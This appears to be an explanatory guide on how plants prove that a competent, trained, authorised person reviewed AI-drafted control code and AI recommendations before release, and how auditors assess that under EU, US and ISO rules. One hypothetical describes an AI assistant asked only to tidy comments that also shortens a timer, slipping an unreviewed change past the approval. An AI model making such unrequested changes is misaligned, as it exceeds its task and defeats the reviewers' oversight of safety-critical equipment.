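# Evidence of competent human authority in AI-assisted industrial automation and how auditors assess it

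## What must be shown, and who asks for it

AI-assisted automation is industrial control work in which an AI system drafts control programs or documents, recommends an action to an operator, or acts on equipment within limits. Factories, utilities and process plants use it to save engineering time and run equipment more efficiently. A mistake can injure people, release chemicals or halt production, so those who oversee a plant ask for proof that a competent person with the authority to reject the AI's output checked it before it reached the running process. Plant engineers assemble that proof, and auditors judge it.

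### The equipment, and how a plant changes it

Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Most of it works through control loops, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures, for example, the level in a tank and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to a valve, motor or other actuator. The loop then repeats, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

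In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment according to a stored program. An engineer writes the program on a workstation and downloads it to the PLC. On a small assembly line the PLC may run the process with hardly any human involvement. In a larger plant, or across a network of pumping stations, a supervisory system collects readings from many such controllers, displays them to operators and sends the controllers new set points.

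A safety system has the narrower job of bringing the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a dangerous threshold, for example by shutting a fuel valve. Engineers have traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from ordinary control so that it would keep working if ordinary control failed. NIST notes that some newer designs let the two communicate or even share a device. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly.

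Engineers must take changes to any of this through management of change, the procedure by which a plant proposes, assesses, approves and records a modification. It leads up to release, the decision that lets the change affect real equipment, product or people. The procedure is slower than its office equivalent because, according to NIST, control engineers have to assess a change together with security and IT staff, the vendor and the plant both have to test new software, and the plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. The slower pace gives the reviewer, the named person who checks an AI output and may accept, alter or refuse it, time for a real check. AI mostly changes how fast the proposals arrive.

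### Where the last chance to refuse lies

Vendors already sell tools that draft PLC code. Siemens says its Eigen Engineering Agent plans, writes and validates control programs from end to end, and that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use it. It also says the agent can structure a new project in minutes, a task that takes an experienced team days. Siemens does not mention in its announcement who approves the finished program. Schneider Electric, which claims that a similar assistant cuts development time by 30 to 50 per cent, says that experts review and validate the drafts and feed their corrections back to improve later ones. Correcting a draft to improve the tool is not the same as approving a particular program, so a plant that relied on this feedback would have to show the approval separately.

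The last chance to refuse drafted code is when it is downloaded to the controller. NIST recommends leaving the key switch on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position unless someone is actively programming them, so on many models someone must physically turn the key before downloading code. After that, the program runs without further human approval. A fault may stay hidden for a long time because, as Armenta warns control engineers in *AI-Generated Code*, code can compile, work under normal conditions and fail only when an exception occurs. Armenta recommends simulating the logic before deployment and testing interlocks (conditions that block an unsafe action), communication failures and abnormal sequences. A drafted procedure is a little easier to stop. The formal point of refusal is the approval that issues the document, but an operator can still stop at a step that makes no sense.

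AI that recommends or acts raises different problems, and the most direct official treatment is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other agencies. For systems that only recommend, such as a model that predicts when a machine will need maintenance, CISA suggests putting the recommendations through the plant's existing change management. That works well for a proposal to replace a generator part. It fits less well when the software proposes raising a temperature by two degrees inside a range that the plant has already approved, because operators make adjustments like that all day without a change request. There the last chance to refuse is the operator's own keystroke, and the evidence is whatever the supervisory system logs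 about it. (If the software applies its recommendation unless the operator objects within thirty seconds, it is acting, whatever the supplier calls it.)

An AI system that sends commands itself may leave no time for a person to approve each one, particularly in a loop that repeats many times a second. CISA warns that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice, and advises plants to limit active control without a human in the loop. Where AI updates control logic, the guidance recommends building in points at which a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change of state brings a person in. Outside those points, the last chance to refuse an action before it happens comes much earlier, when somebody approves the AI's operating limits and switches it on. After that, the operator can only override the AI or fall back to conventional or manual control. An override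 limits the harm from an action that has already begun, so an evidence file should not present it as prior approval.

CISA holds that plants should almost certainly not let large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make safety decisions. Its guidance also maps AI uses onto the Purdue Model, a common scheme that ranks plant equipment from Level 0 (sensors and actuators) to Level 5 (corporate networks). It places predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5. The map is a reasonable start for an inventory, but the level where a model runs doesn't reliably show where its output takes effect. For example, code that a language model drafts on an office computer can end up in a Level 1 controller.

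### The claim in five parts

The plant must show that a named person was competent, had training for this task, had authority, checked the AI's output before release, and left a record. All five must hold for the same person and the same version of the same change. Plants easily overlook this because the personnel office tends to keep the competence records while engineering keeps the approvals.

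A hypothetical example shows how each part can fail on its own. Engineers at a water works use an AI assistant to revise the PLC program that starts a standby chlorine pump when the main pump fails.

Suppose the reviewer is an electrical engineer with twenty years at the plant. She has taken the course on reviewing AI-drafted code, has written authority to refuse it, and signed the right version the day before the download. Nobody has ever seen her find a fault in a PLC program. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. Her file proves her seniority and attendance, but not that ability.

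Suppose the reviewer is instead a controls engineer who has shown, on test programs, that he finds faults reliably. In March the plant replaced its AI assistant, which proposed changes to single lines, with one that rewrites the whole block. The engineer was trained only on the old assistant, so he reads the lines in the change request and leaves the rest unchecked. CISA recommends training that enables staff to validate AI outputs and to know what to do when an output is wrong. He can do neither if he doesn't know how much of the code the tool has changed. Even if he had read the whole block out of habit, the plant would still have broken any rule that requires reviewers to train on the tool in use.

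Approval records can look complete even when the person approving a change has no authority to stop it. Suppose a capable, trained shift technician checks a program on time, approves it and records the approval. The production manager's account can download any program to the controller regardless of the technician's decision, and last autumn the manager did so despite an objection to a different change. The technician sincerely approved this program, but a refusal would not have stopped it.

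The obvious timing failure is a signature dated after the download, but a review can also fail when every date is in order. For example, a reviewer signs version 3 on Tuesday. That evening a colleague asks the assistant to tidy the comments in the code, and the assistant produces version 4, which also shortens a timer. On Wednesday the plant downloads version 4, which no reviewer has seen.

Finally, a reviewer with the ability, training and authority may check the right version at the right time, but approve it under "ENG1", a login that three engineers share and that the assistant also uses to save its work. The test results on file show that the program went through simulation before the download, but not who approved it, or even whether the approver was a person. CISA recommends identifying the AI in logs separately from users and machines, which would at least have shown whether a person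 gave the approval.

### Who asks

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the plant. A first-party audit is internal. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party examines the plant. Independent bodies carry out third-party audits, which include certification and statutory inspection. Functional safety assessors do related work that ISO's scheme does not list separately. They judge whether a particular safety system reduces risk as much as the plant claims.

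| Who asks | Source of the power to ask | What they usually want to see | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | The plant's own management | Any records and staff that management opens to them | Corrective action and a report to senior managers |
| Customer | The contract | Records behind the goods or services the customer buys | A demand for correction, a hold on deliveries, loss of the contract |
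| Certification body | The plant's agreement with the body | Evidence that the management system meets the chosen standard | A deadline for correction; refusal, suspension or withdrawal of the certificate |
| Functional safety assessor | Safety standards, and the laws or contracts that invoke them | Safety requirements, test results, competence records | Rework, and delay to start-up or to the modification |
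| Government inspector | Legislation | Whatever the law allows, often including site access and interviews | An order to correct or stop, a penalty, prosecution |

The details of what must be shown, and to whom, vary by country, industry and contract. A regulator may put its objections in a formal warning letter, as one did with the company Purolea. It is best to find a shared login during an internal audit, because the consequences then stay inside the plant.

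A functional safety assessor will want to know early whether AI had any part in the safety system. Being told that it drafted only the ordinary control logic is helpful but incomplete, because poor ordinary control can push a process towards its danger thresholds and so trigger the safety system more often than its designers assumed.

People who review evidence remotely depend more heavily on the file. The main changes in the 2026 edition of the ISO guidelines concern remote auditing, in which the auditor examines a site from another location. A remote reviewer may not be able to clear up an ambiguous signature as they could in the control room, with the program open on the screen.

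### From criterion to finding

An audit criterion is the requirement against which an auditor compares the evidence. ISO counts laws, contracts and industry standards as possible criteria, along with a plant's own policies and work instructions. Much of the advice on AI is voluntary, so an auditor cannot fault a plant merely for departing from the CISA guidance, but can do so once the plant has written that guidance into a procedure or accepted it in a contract. A loosely worded procedure can also commit a plant to more than it intended. If the procedure says that "a qualified engineer reviews all AI output", the requirement covers every email the assistant drafts.

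Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criterion and that the auditor can verify. An engineer's account in an interview therefore counts, provided something else supports it. The auditor compares the evidence with the criterion, and the resulting finding is either conformity or nonconformity (compliance or non-compliance for legal requirements). In the example of the tidied comments, the criterion might be a site rule that a named reviewer approves the exact version before download. The evidence is an approval of version 3 and a controller log that lists version 4, so the finding is nonconformity, even if version 4 runs perfectly for years.

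Auditors also distinguish the design of a control from its operation. A control is designed effectively if it would achieve its purpose when everyone follows it. The water works fails on design as long as the production manager can download a program over an objection, however diligent its reviewers are. A control operates effectively if it works in practice over a period. If the works removes the manager's permission, but over the next six months its engineers send nine of forty AI-drafted changes through an emergency route that skips the reviewer, the design has improved but the operation is poor. An auditor could not detect this from a flawless file on one of the other thirty-one changes, which is a reason to start from the controller's own list of downloads and ask for the matching files.

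Even a complete set of files may demonstrate only one part of effectiveness, which ISO defines as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. Forty approvals on time are good evidence of the planned activity. They don't show whether the intended result, keeping faulty programs from reaching the chlorine pump, was achieved, because they would look the same if the reviewers had signed without reading.

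## Which laws, standards and guidance set the test

An auditor can hold a plant only to requirements that apply to its particular use of AI, and few of those mention AI. Most come from older law on machinery, medicines, food or electricity supply, or from the plant's own procedures. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are mainly AI safety components in certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, including water and electricity supply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed most of those duties.

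The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A plant that buys an AI tool is normally a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies mainly to manufacturers. The US rule 21 CFR 211.22 binds makers of medicines, and the EU has drafted an annex on AI, Annex 22, to its own rules for medicine makers. The CISA guidance on operational technology and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 bind only those who adopt them. A European standard on human oversight is still in draft.

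| Instrument | Whom it binds | From what date | The person | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | 2 February 2025; present wording from 27 July 2026 | Measures to support staff's AI literacy, with no guaranteed level | None specified |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system | None in this article |
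| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates as Article 14 | Competence, training, authority and support | System logs for at least six months |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers, including plants that build machines for their own use | 20 January 2027; AI requirements to follow by 2 August 2028 | No rule on who reviews a plant's changes | Interventions and safety-software versions for five years; some safety decisions for one year |
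| CISA guidance | Nobody, unless a plant or contract adopts it | December 2025 | Staff who can validate AI outputs | Logs that identify the AI separately |
| 21 CFR 211.22 | Makers of finished medicines for the US market | In force | A quality control unit with authority to approve or reject | Written responsibilities and procedures |
| Draft EU GMP Annex 22 | Nobody yet | Not in force | Operators whose training and performance the plant monitors | Records of human review |
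| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Published December 2023 | Competent staff with assigned authority | Evidence of competence |
| Draft European standard prEN 18229-1 | Nobody yet, and voluntary once final | Draft | Design for human oversight | Logging |

### What the AI Act asks of suppliers and plants

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the plant to put in place.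 The provider's instructions belong in the plant's file because they determine part of what the plant has to do.

The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of this responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A provider could point to a warning in the manual, but that would be little evidence of whether a particular reviewer still notices errors after approving thirty correct drafts in a row.

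The plant's own duty comes from Article 26(2). According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight of a high-risk system to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to what a plant has to prove, but Article 26 doesn't define these terms or prescribe a degree, course or pass mark, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. An auditor therefore has to work out what the task requires, and the best sources are the provider's instructions and the plant's own assessment of what a wrong output could do.

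"Support" is the easiest of the four to forget. It should probably include enough time, access to a test system and somebody to consult. For example, a senior engineer with plenty of authority has very little support if they have to check forty outputs in an afternoon.

Neither article requires anyone to approve an individual output before it takes effect, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A plant might satisfy both articles with a capable supervisor who watches the system run and can stop it. The requirement to check a change before release nearly always comes from elsewhere, usually the site's management of change procedure, so an evidence file that cites only the AI Act for that check cites the wrong criterion.

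Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system, to suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, and to tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace. They must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for some plants with one major shutdown a year, because staff may not discover a bad start-up setting until the next start-up, after the log has been deleted. The log may also omit the reviewer's decision, which is often stored in a separate change-management database with its own deletion date.

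Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to providers and deployers whether or not their systems are high-risk. It used to require them to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the amendment, they must instead take measures to support its development, taking account of each person's knowledge and experience and the context of use. The amended text expressly doesn't require them to guarantee a particular level in any individual. The law firm White & Case advises businesses to keep records of the measures they take (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Course attendance is reasonable evidence for Article 4 but would be poor evidence for Article 26(2), which requires the person assigned to the task to have the competence it needs.

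### What the 2026 amendment delayed and narrowed

The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, and warns companies not to count on a further extension. Before those dates, an auditor cannot record a legal non-compliance with Article 26(2), although a customer's contract may include the article's wording.

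A high-risk system that reached the market or entered service before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The test applies to the type and model, so a unit delivered in 2029 may be exempt if the supplier lawfully sold an identical one in 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A plant that relies on this exception should hold the supplier's statement of the first date of sale and a history of design changes since. The supplier should also specify in the statement whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change, but suppliers often leave this out.

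The amendment also redefined "safety component", a term on which much of the high-risk classification depends. The term now covers a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, as well as one whose failure or malfunction endangers them. A new provision excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, automation, quality control and similar tasks. The amendment's next paragraph makes an exception to this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

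A product called an "optimiser" can therefore still be a safety component. If a model adjusts the air supply to a furnace to save gas, the engineer has to ask what happens when the adjustment is wrong, and whether an independent device shuts the gas valve in time. Even if the model is a safety component, it is high-risk only if it also belongs to a listed use or to a regulated product that needs third-party assessment. The Act still applies directly to pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in process plants.

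### AI inside machines

Machinery no longer does. The amendment moved it from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, which holds products whose own legislation is to carry the AI requirements. For a high-risk safety component in a machine, Articles 14 and 26 no longer apply directly. (Read literally, the amended text disapplies even Article 4 for such a component, though it still covers the chatbot in the plant's office.)

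In their place, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and the provider's duties on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They don't have to reflect Article 26, so unless the Commission goes further, a factory that runs an AI-equipped press will have no EU duty modelled on Article 26(2) to put a competent, trained and authorised person in charge of overseeing the AI.

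Older workplace law fills some of the gap. The EU's 2009 directive on work equipment requires employers to train the workers who use it. If equipment carries a specific risk, the employer must restrict its use to workers given that task and designate the workers who modify it. An auditor can already ask for the designation and the training record, whether a person or an AI system drafted the modification.

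The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when the EU repeals the older Machinery Directive, according to the machinery-safety consultancy IBF Solutions. The Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as such systems embedded in a machine. A model that its maker froze before delivery does not clearly fit that wording, so the plant should ask the manufacturer how it classified the model and why.

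The European Union requires control systems for machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to let people correct it at all times. The control system must also be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and to keep each item for one year after collecting it.

Another logging rule applies to machinery with or without AI. The control system must keep a tracing log of interventions, and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine reaches the market, for five years after the upload. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. These records would help to show which version was running, but they don't necessarily show who approved it. The Regulation requires the five-year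 and one-year records only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so a customer's auditor needs a contract or the plant's consent to see them.

A plant can also become a manufacturer without intending to. The Regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not plan, and that creates a hazard or increases a risk and so requires certain further protective measures. Anyone who makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. The Regulation makes no exception for AI-drafted code, so this could happen if engineers used such code to speed up a press, then found that the press needed another light curtain wired into its safety controller.

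### Which infrastructure uses stay high-risk

The amendment did not change the Act's list of infrastructure uses. The list covers AI safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include chemical works, refineries or food factories.

The Commission's draft guidelines interpret "high-risk" fairly narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, a system is high-risk under the draft only if it is a safety component, serves one of the listed sectors and belongs to an operator that its government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The system must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting a situation that may lead directly to physical harm or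 by supervising another safety system.

The designation test would have odd results, since two neighbouring water companies could run the same model and only one be subject to Article 26. Operators need not tell their suppliers whether they are designated and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in the purchase documents, so the purchase specification may be the only evidence an outside auditor sees. The Act's own list contains no such test. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A utility that relies only on not being designated is therefore taking a legal risk, and should at least record that it is doing so.

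The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of draft examples, is more useful for everyday decisions. It treats an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk, along with a model that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk, because it does not control safety functions and the existing safety systems still operate independently. Patrol robots in a heating plant are not high-risk either, because they can detect a problem but not intervene. Independent protection matters a lot in these examples, so a drawing that shows it is worth keeping with the classification.

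### Medicines

For decades, 21 CFR 211.22 has required drug manufacturers to have a quality control unit with the responsibility and authority to approve or reject materials, packaging, labelling and finished drug products. The unit must also approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, and the company must put the unit's responsibilities in writing. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it still applies if a language model drafts a cleaning procedure that affects purity, and the unit must be able to reject that procedure.

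Similarly, Annex 11 of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, which covers computerised systems, already expects staff to have suitable qualifications, access rights and defined responsibilities. Draft Annex 22 would add rules specifically for AI. It covers static models, which do not learn during use, and deterministic models, which give the same output for the same input (point 1). The draft would exclude generative AI and language models from critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified and trained staff would always be responsible for deciding whether these models' output was suitable.

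Under point 3.3, a company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision would have to describe the operator's responsibility as part of the model's intended use. It would also have to monitor the operator's training and consistent performance, as it would for any manual process. Point 10.5 adds that the company should keep records of the human review. The company may have to review or test every output under a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the model has been tested. These points are more demanding than Article 26(2) because the company would have to measure the reviewer's performance.

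Annex 22 was still a draft after the European Medicines Agency's workshop in mid-2026, so an inspector cannot yet cite it as a requirement. A company that bases its procedures on the draft should record which version it used, since the numbering and wording could change.

### Guidance and standards that plants choose to adopt

Outside the EU and the medicines industry, the CISA guidance is often the most specific text. Some of it can serve as an audit criterion with little change, such as the advice to put AI recommendations through existing change management. Other parts need more precise wording before a plant can adopt them. For example, the guidance advises that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions, which is too vague for an auditor to test. A site could instead prohibit language models from tripping, resetting or bypassing a safety function or changing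 its settings, and allow no site manager to grant an exception. An auditor can check that rule against the controller's access list.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system for AI. An organisation that adopts it must work out what competence it needs from people whose work affects the AI's performance, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of that competence. It must also assign responsibilities and authority. The standard has an annex of further controls, including one on event logs. The organisation decides which controls it needs and records its reasons in a statement of applicability, so the auditor should read that statement before asking for a log.

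An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies only to its stated scope. A certificate for "development of AI software at head office" is not useful evidence of who checked a PLC program at a separate factory. Even if the scope includes the factory, certification auditors work from samples and may not have opened the file for the change in question.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU lists the finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the AI Act requirements the standard covers. This presumption will help the provider show that its stop button and displays are adequate, but not that the plant assigned a competent person to use them.

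### Three scoping cases

To find the criteria for a particular use, the engineer should first consider what the output can do to the process, then what kind of AI produced it, and then who supplied the system, who uses it, where, and since when. For each requirement that applies, the file should cite the exact clause and the fact that makes it apply. It should also briefly list the requirements that might be expected to apply but do not, because an auditor will ask about them.

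**Code for a food plant.** An engineer at an EU dairy asks a language model to draft PLC code that spaces out bottles on a conveyor. The code has no safety function. Food production is not a listed use under the AI Act, and the drafting tool is not a safety component of the conveyor, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply and will not start to apply in 2027 or 2028. The dairy's only AI-specific duty is to support its engineers' AI literacy under Article 4. Once downloaded to the controller, the code is an ordinary program with no AI in it, so the Machinery Regulation's rules on machine learning don't apply either.

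The criteria therefore come from the dairy's management of change procedure, workplace safety law and any customer contract. A usable criterion would be that a named controls engineer approves the exact version before download. Somebody competent also has to confirm that the code has no safety function, which is an easy step to skip. If the program contains the timer for holding milk at pasteurisation temperature, EU food hygiene law requires the dairy to review its hazard-control procedures when it modifies the process. If the program can affect a machine guard or an emergency stop, the functional safety standards add their own competence and assessment requirements.

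A transmission company in the EU wants a model to move load between lines by sending switching commands every few minutes. Electricity supply is a listed use, so whether the model is high-risk depends mainly on whether it is a safety component. The European Commission's examples on this point are hard to reconcile. It treats a model as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check. It also excludes a supervised model that forecasts imbalances, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the draft guidelines human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so supervision does not seem to explain the difference.

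The transmission company should plan as if its model is high-risk. If a system that only supports decisions on load distribution is in scope, it would be strange to leave out one that makes them, and a bad command could cut power to people who depend on it for medical equipment. The best counterargument is that the model only optimises, because protective relays disconnect overloaded lines independently. That argument may hold for a model whose worst error wastes money, but it is much weaker when the worst error is a blackout, because relays protect lines by disconnecting them, which can itself cut off power.

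If the company first puts the model into service after 2 December 2027, it will need competent, trained, authorised and supported overseers and at least six months of logs. The Commission's reading, if it prevails, would limit these requirements to designated critical entities. Before that date, no AI-specific rule governs who oversees the model. EU electricity law already requires transmission companies to train and certify the staff who run the network in real time, and North American reliability standards also require certified operators. An auditor can already use those rules to ask who may take control back from the model. The company's own change procedure covers who approves the model's operating limits.

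A manufacturer that sells in the US and the EU uses a vision model on a packing line to photograph tablets and divert the chipped ones. The AI Act does not list medicines manufacture as a high-risk use, and the products it regulates include medical devices but not medicines. The model checks tablet quality and has no role in protecting the machine's operators, so the manufacturer can treat it as outside the high-risk rules.

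The quality rules are much stricter. Under 21 CFR 211.22, the quality control unit has to approve the specification that defines an unacceptable chip in a tablet, though it doesn't have to inspect every tablet. Changing the model's rejection threshold changes which tablets reach patients, so the unit should approve that too. If a shift supervisor can loosen the threshold without the unit's approval, the manufacturer has failed to keep that authority with the unit, even if the unit signed every document it received.

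Under draft Annex 22, a frozen model that gives the same result for the same image would be within scope, and the manufacturer could let it decide alone after testing it thoroughly. If the manufacturer instead tested it less because an inspector makes the final decision, points 3.3 and 10.5 would apply to the inspector. An inspector who sees only the diverted tablets can recover good ones but will never see a chipped tablet that the model let through, so there is no human review of that error to record.

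## Showing that the reviewer is competent and trained

The AI Act requires competent overseers but gives no method for deciding who is competent. Engineers who build electronic safety systems have faced that question for decades, largely because people cause so many of the failures. Generowicz (2013), in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment*, attributes at least 90 per cent of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012 to combinations of systematic failures, most of which begin with human error in specification, design, installation or operation. Safety engineers' methods need only small changes to suit the review of AI output.

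### What safety standards and regulators require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Its first edition said mostly that people "should" have appropriate training, knowledge and experience. According to Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety*, the second edition made competence a requirement for everyone who carries out a defined activity. Generowicz quotes the test as "appropriate competence" that is "relevant to the specific duties", followed by continued assessment. Some guidance in use still has the older "should", so anyone citing the clause needs to check the edition. The standard does not require everyone to be a specialist. According to the 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines*, for example, a person who installs a pressure transmitter must be competent to do that but need not be an expert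 in functional safety.

IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. It requires people, departments and organisations to be "competent to carry out the activities for which they are accountable". Primatech's *Process Safety Competence and the IEC 61511 Standard* explains that the plant must consider and document their engineering knowledge, training and experience, and their knowledge of safety engineering. Since 2016 the plant has also needed a procedure for managing competence. The plant must assess individuals periodically against the work they do, and again when the person in a role changes. exida's *Competency and IEC61511* points out that this includes operations and maintenance staff.

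The standard sets no interval or method for these assessments. In exida's *Are you undertaking periodic personnel performance assessments*, the consultant Steve Gandy suggests assessing people annually or "bi-annually", on the job or in writing. "Bi-annually" could mean every six months or every twenty-four, so a plant that adopts his interval should state it in months. Two years after the requirement appeared, Gandy found that many of the companies he spoke to were not doing the assessments.

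The fullest instructions come from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE's *Why is competence important?* defines competence as the ability to carry out responsibilities and activities to a recognised standard "on a regular basis", and treats training as necessary but not enough. HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), written with two professional bodies, sets out 15 principles for managing the people who work on such systems. Companies don't have to follow these principles, but one that does will normally be doing enough to comply with the British law that HSE enforces. The effort should match the risk, so a bottling line doesn't need as much paperwork as a refinery.

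The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. Under paragraph (g)(3), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires the employer to confirm that each employee involved in operating a process has received and understood the training. The employer must prepare a record of the employee's identity, the training date and "the means used to verify that the employee understood the training". An attendance list doesn't include that last item. The rule doesn't prescribe the means, but in older training guidance OSHA advises employers to set goals for the training and then evaluate whether people met them. Employers must provide refresher training at least every three years.

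Read literally, paragraph (g) does not cover an engineer who reviews code in an office and never operates the process. Paragraph (l)(3) requires the employer, before the process restarts, to train operators, maintenance staff and contract employees in any change that affects their tasks. A US plant would be sensible to also keep the (g)(3) record for its code reviewers, since this adds only one line to the form.

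### From the task to a dated authorisation

The electrical engineer at the hypothetical water works has long service and a course certificate, but no record of finding faults in PLC programs. The works has to define the review task before it can assess whether she is able to review the program for the standby chlorine pump. It could define the task as comparing each AI-drafted change with the approved requirement and the running version, and finding anything that could stop the standby pump from starting. "Reviews AI output" would be too broad to assess. HSE recommends covering abnormal situations too, and asking what could happen if someone did the work badly. It also suggests looking for ways to depend less on competence. Software that highlights every altered line would help, because nobody would have to spot a shortened timer by eye.

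The next step is to list the knowledge and skills the reviewer needs. HSE wants criteria that cover technical skill, behaviour and underlying knowledge, and that allow a clear-cut assessment. "Finds every condition that would stop the standby pump from starting, in a program she has not seen before" allows one, but "good understanding of PLCs" is too vague. HSE's behaviour criteria include a willingness to point out one's own limitations. For a reviewer, that means refusing a draft she cannot follow instead of assuming it is correct.

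Somebody then assesses the engineer against the list. HSE accepts that certificates can shorten this assessment but not replace it. It suggests asking how closely the context of the certificate test matched the work, and whether the test came straight after the course, since it may then have measured short-term memory. Generowicz argues that the main functional safety qualifications show training and knowledge, not competence. He thinks an examination can test whether someone understands the standards and can do the reliability calculations. He considers it impracticable to examine other abilities, including inspecting software, tracing a check back to its inputs and judging how a change affects safety. These three make up most of a code reviewer's job. His objection is weaker against a practical test, in which the works can give the engineer six old pump programs, some containing faults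 that its staff once found, and watch her review them.

Finding an assessor is harder when the tool is new, since there may be nobody at the plant who has used it longer than the reviewer. HSE expects assessors to be impartial and to meet competence criteria. Testing the reviewer on programs with known faults makes it easier to find an assessor, because the assessor can compare the reviewer's findings with a list of the faults and needs less personal judgement. A controls engineer from another site could check the list.

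HSE gives the example of a fictional PLC designer, John Smith, whom a company assesses for work on emergency shutdown systems in the chemical industry. He presents a good design for sequence control in a car plant, which includes a check of the safety conditions in every state, but he has no specific expertise in shutdown systems. HSE allows a person with minor shortfalls to do a very similar job under well-defined precautions, such as closer supervision.

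Suppose the water works engineer finds the wiring errors in the test programs but misses two timing faults. Her development plan should name the criterion she missed, the action and its date, and later record the outcome. She would learn more by reviewing a dozen real changes beside an experienced controls engineer than by taking another general course on AI. His approval remains the one that counts until she passes.

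Once she passes, the works authorises her for a stated scope. HSE's assessment record contains the criteria met, the context, any restrictions, the action plan, any departure from the normal process, the period of validity and the assessor's name. Her authorisation might read: "May review changes to pump-sequence programs at the north works, drafted with Assistant 4 in single-line mode, until 30 June 2027. May not review safety controllers." HSE also wants people to know these limits and to be free to decline work outside them. (Her power to refuse the change itself depends on a separate formal appointment.)

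A plant should reassess reviewers before their authorisation expires, but with AI, a change to the tool is often a more important trigger than the expiry date. OSHA's refresher interval is three years, and training under *SC40*, the functional safety code of the British research body STFC, is repeated at least every five. A supplier may replace an AI model several times in that period. HSE includes new tools, techniques and equipment among the changes that should prompt a plant to reconsider people's competence, so the authorisation names the assistant's version and mode.

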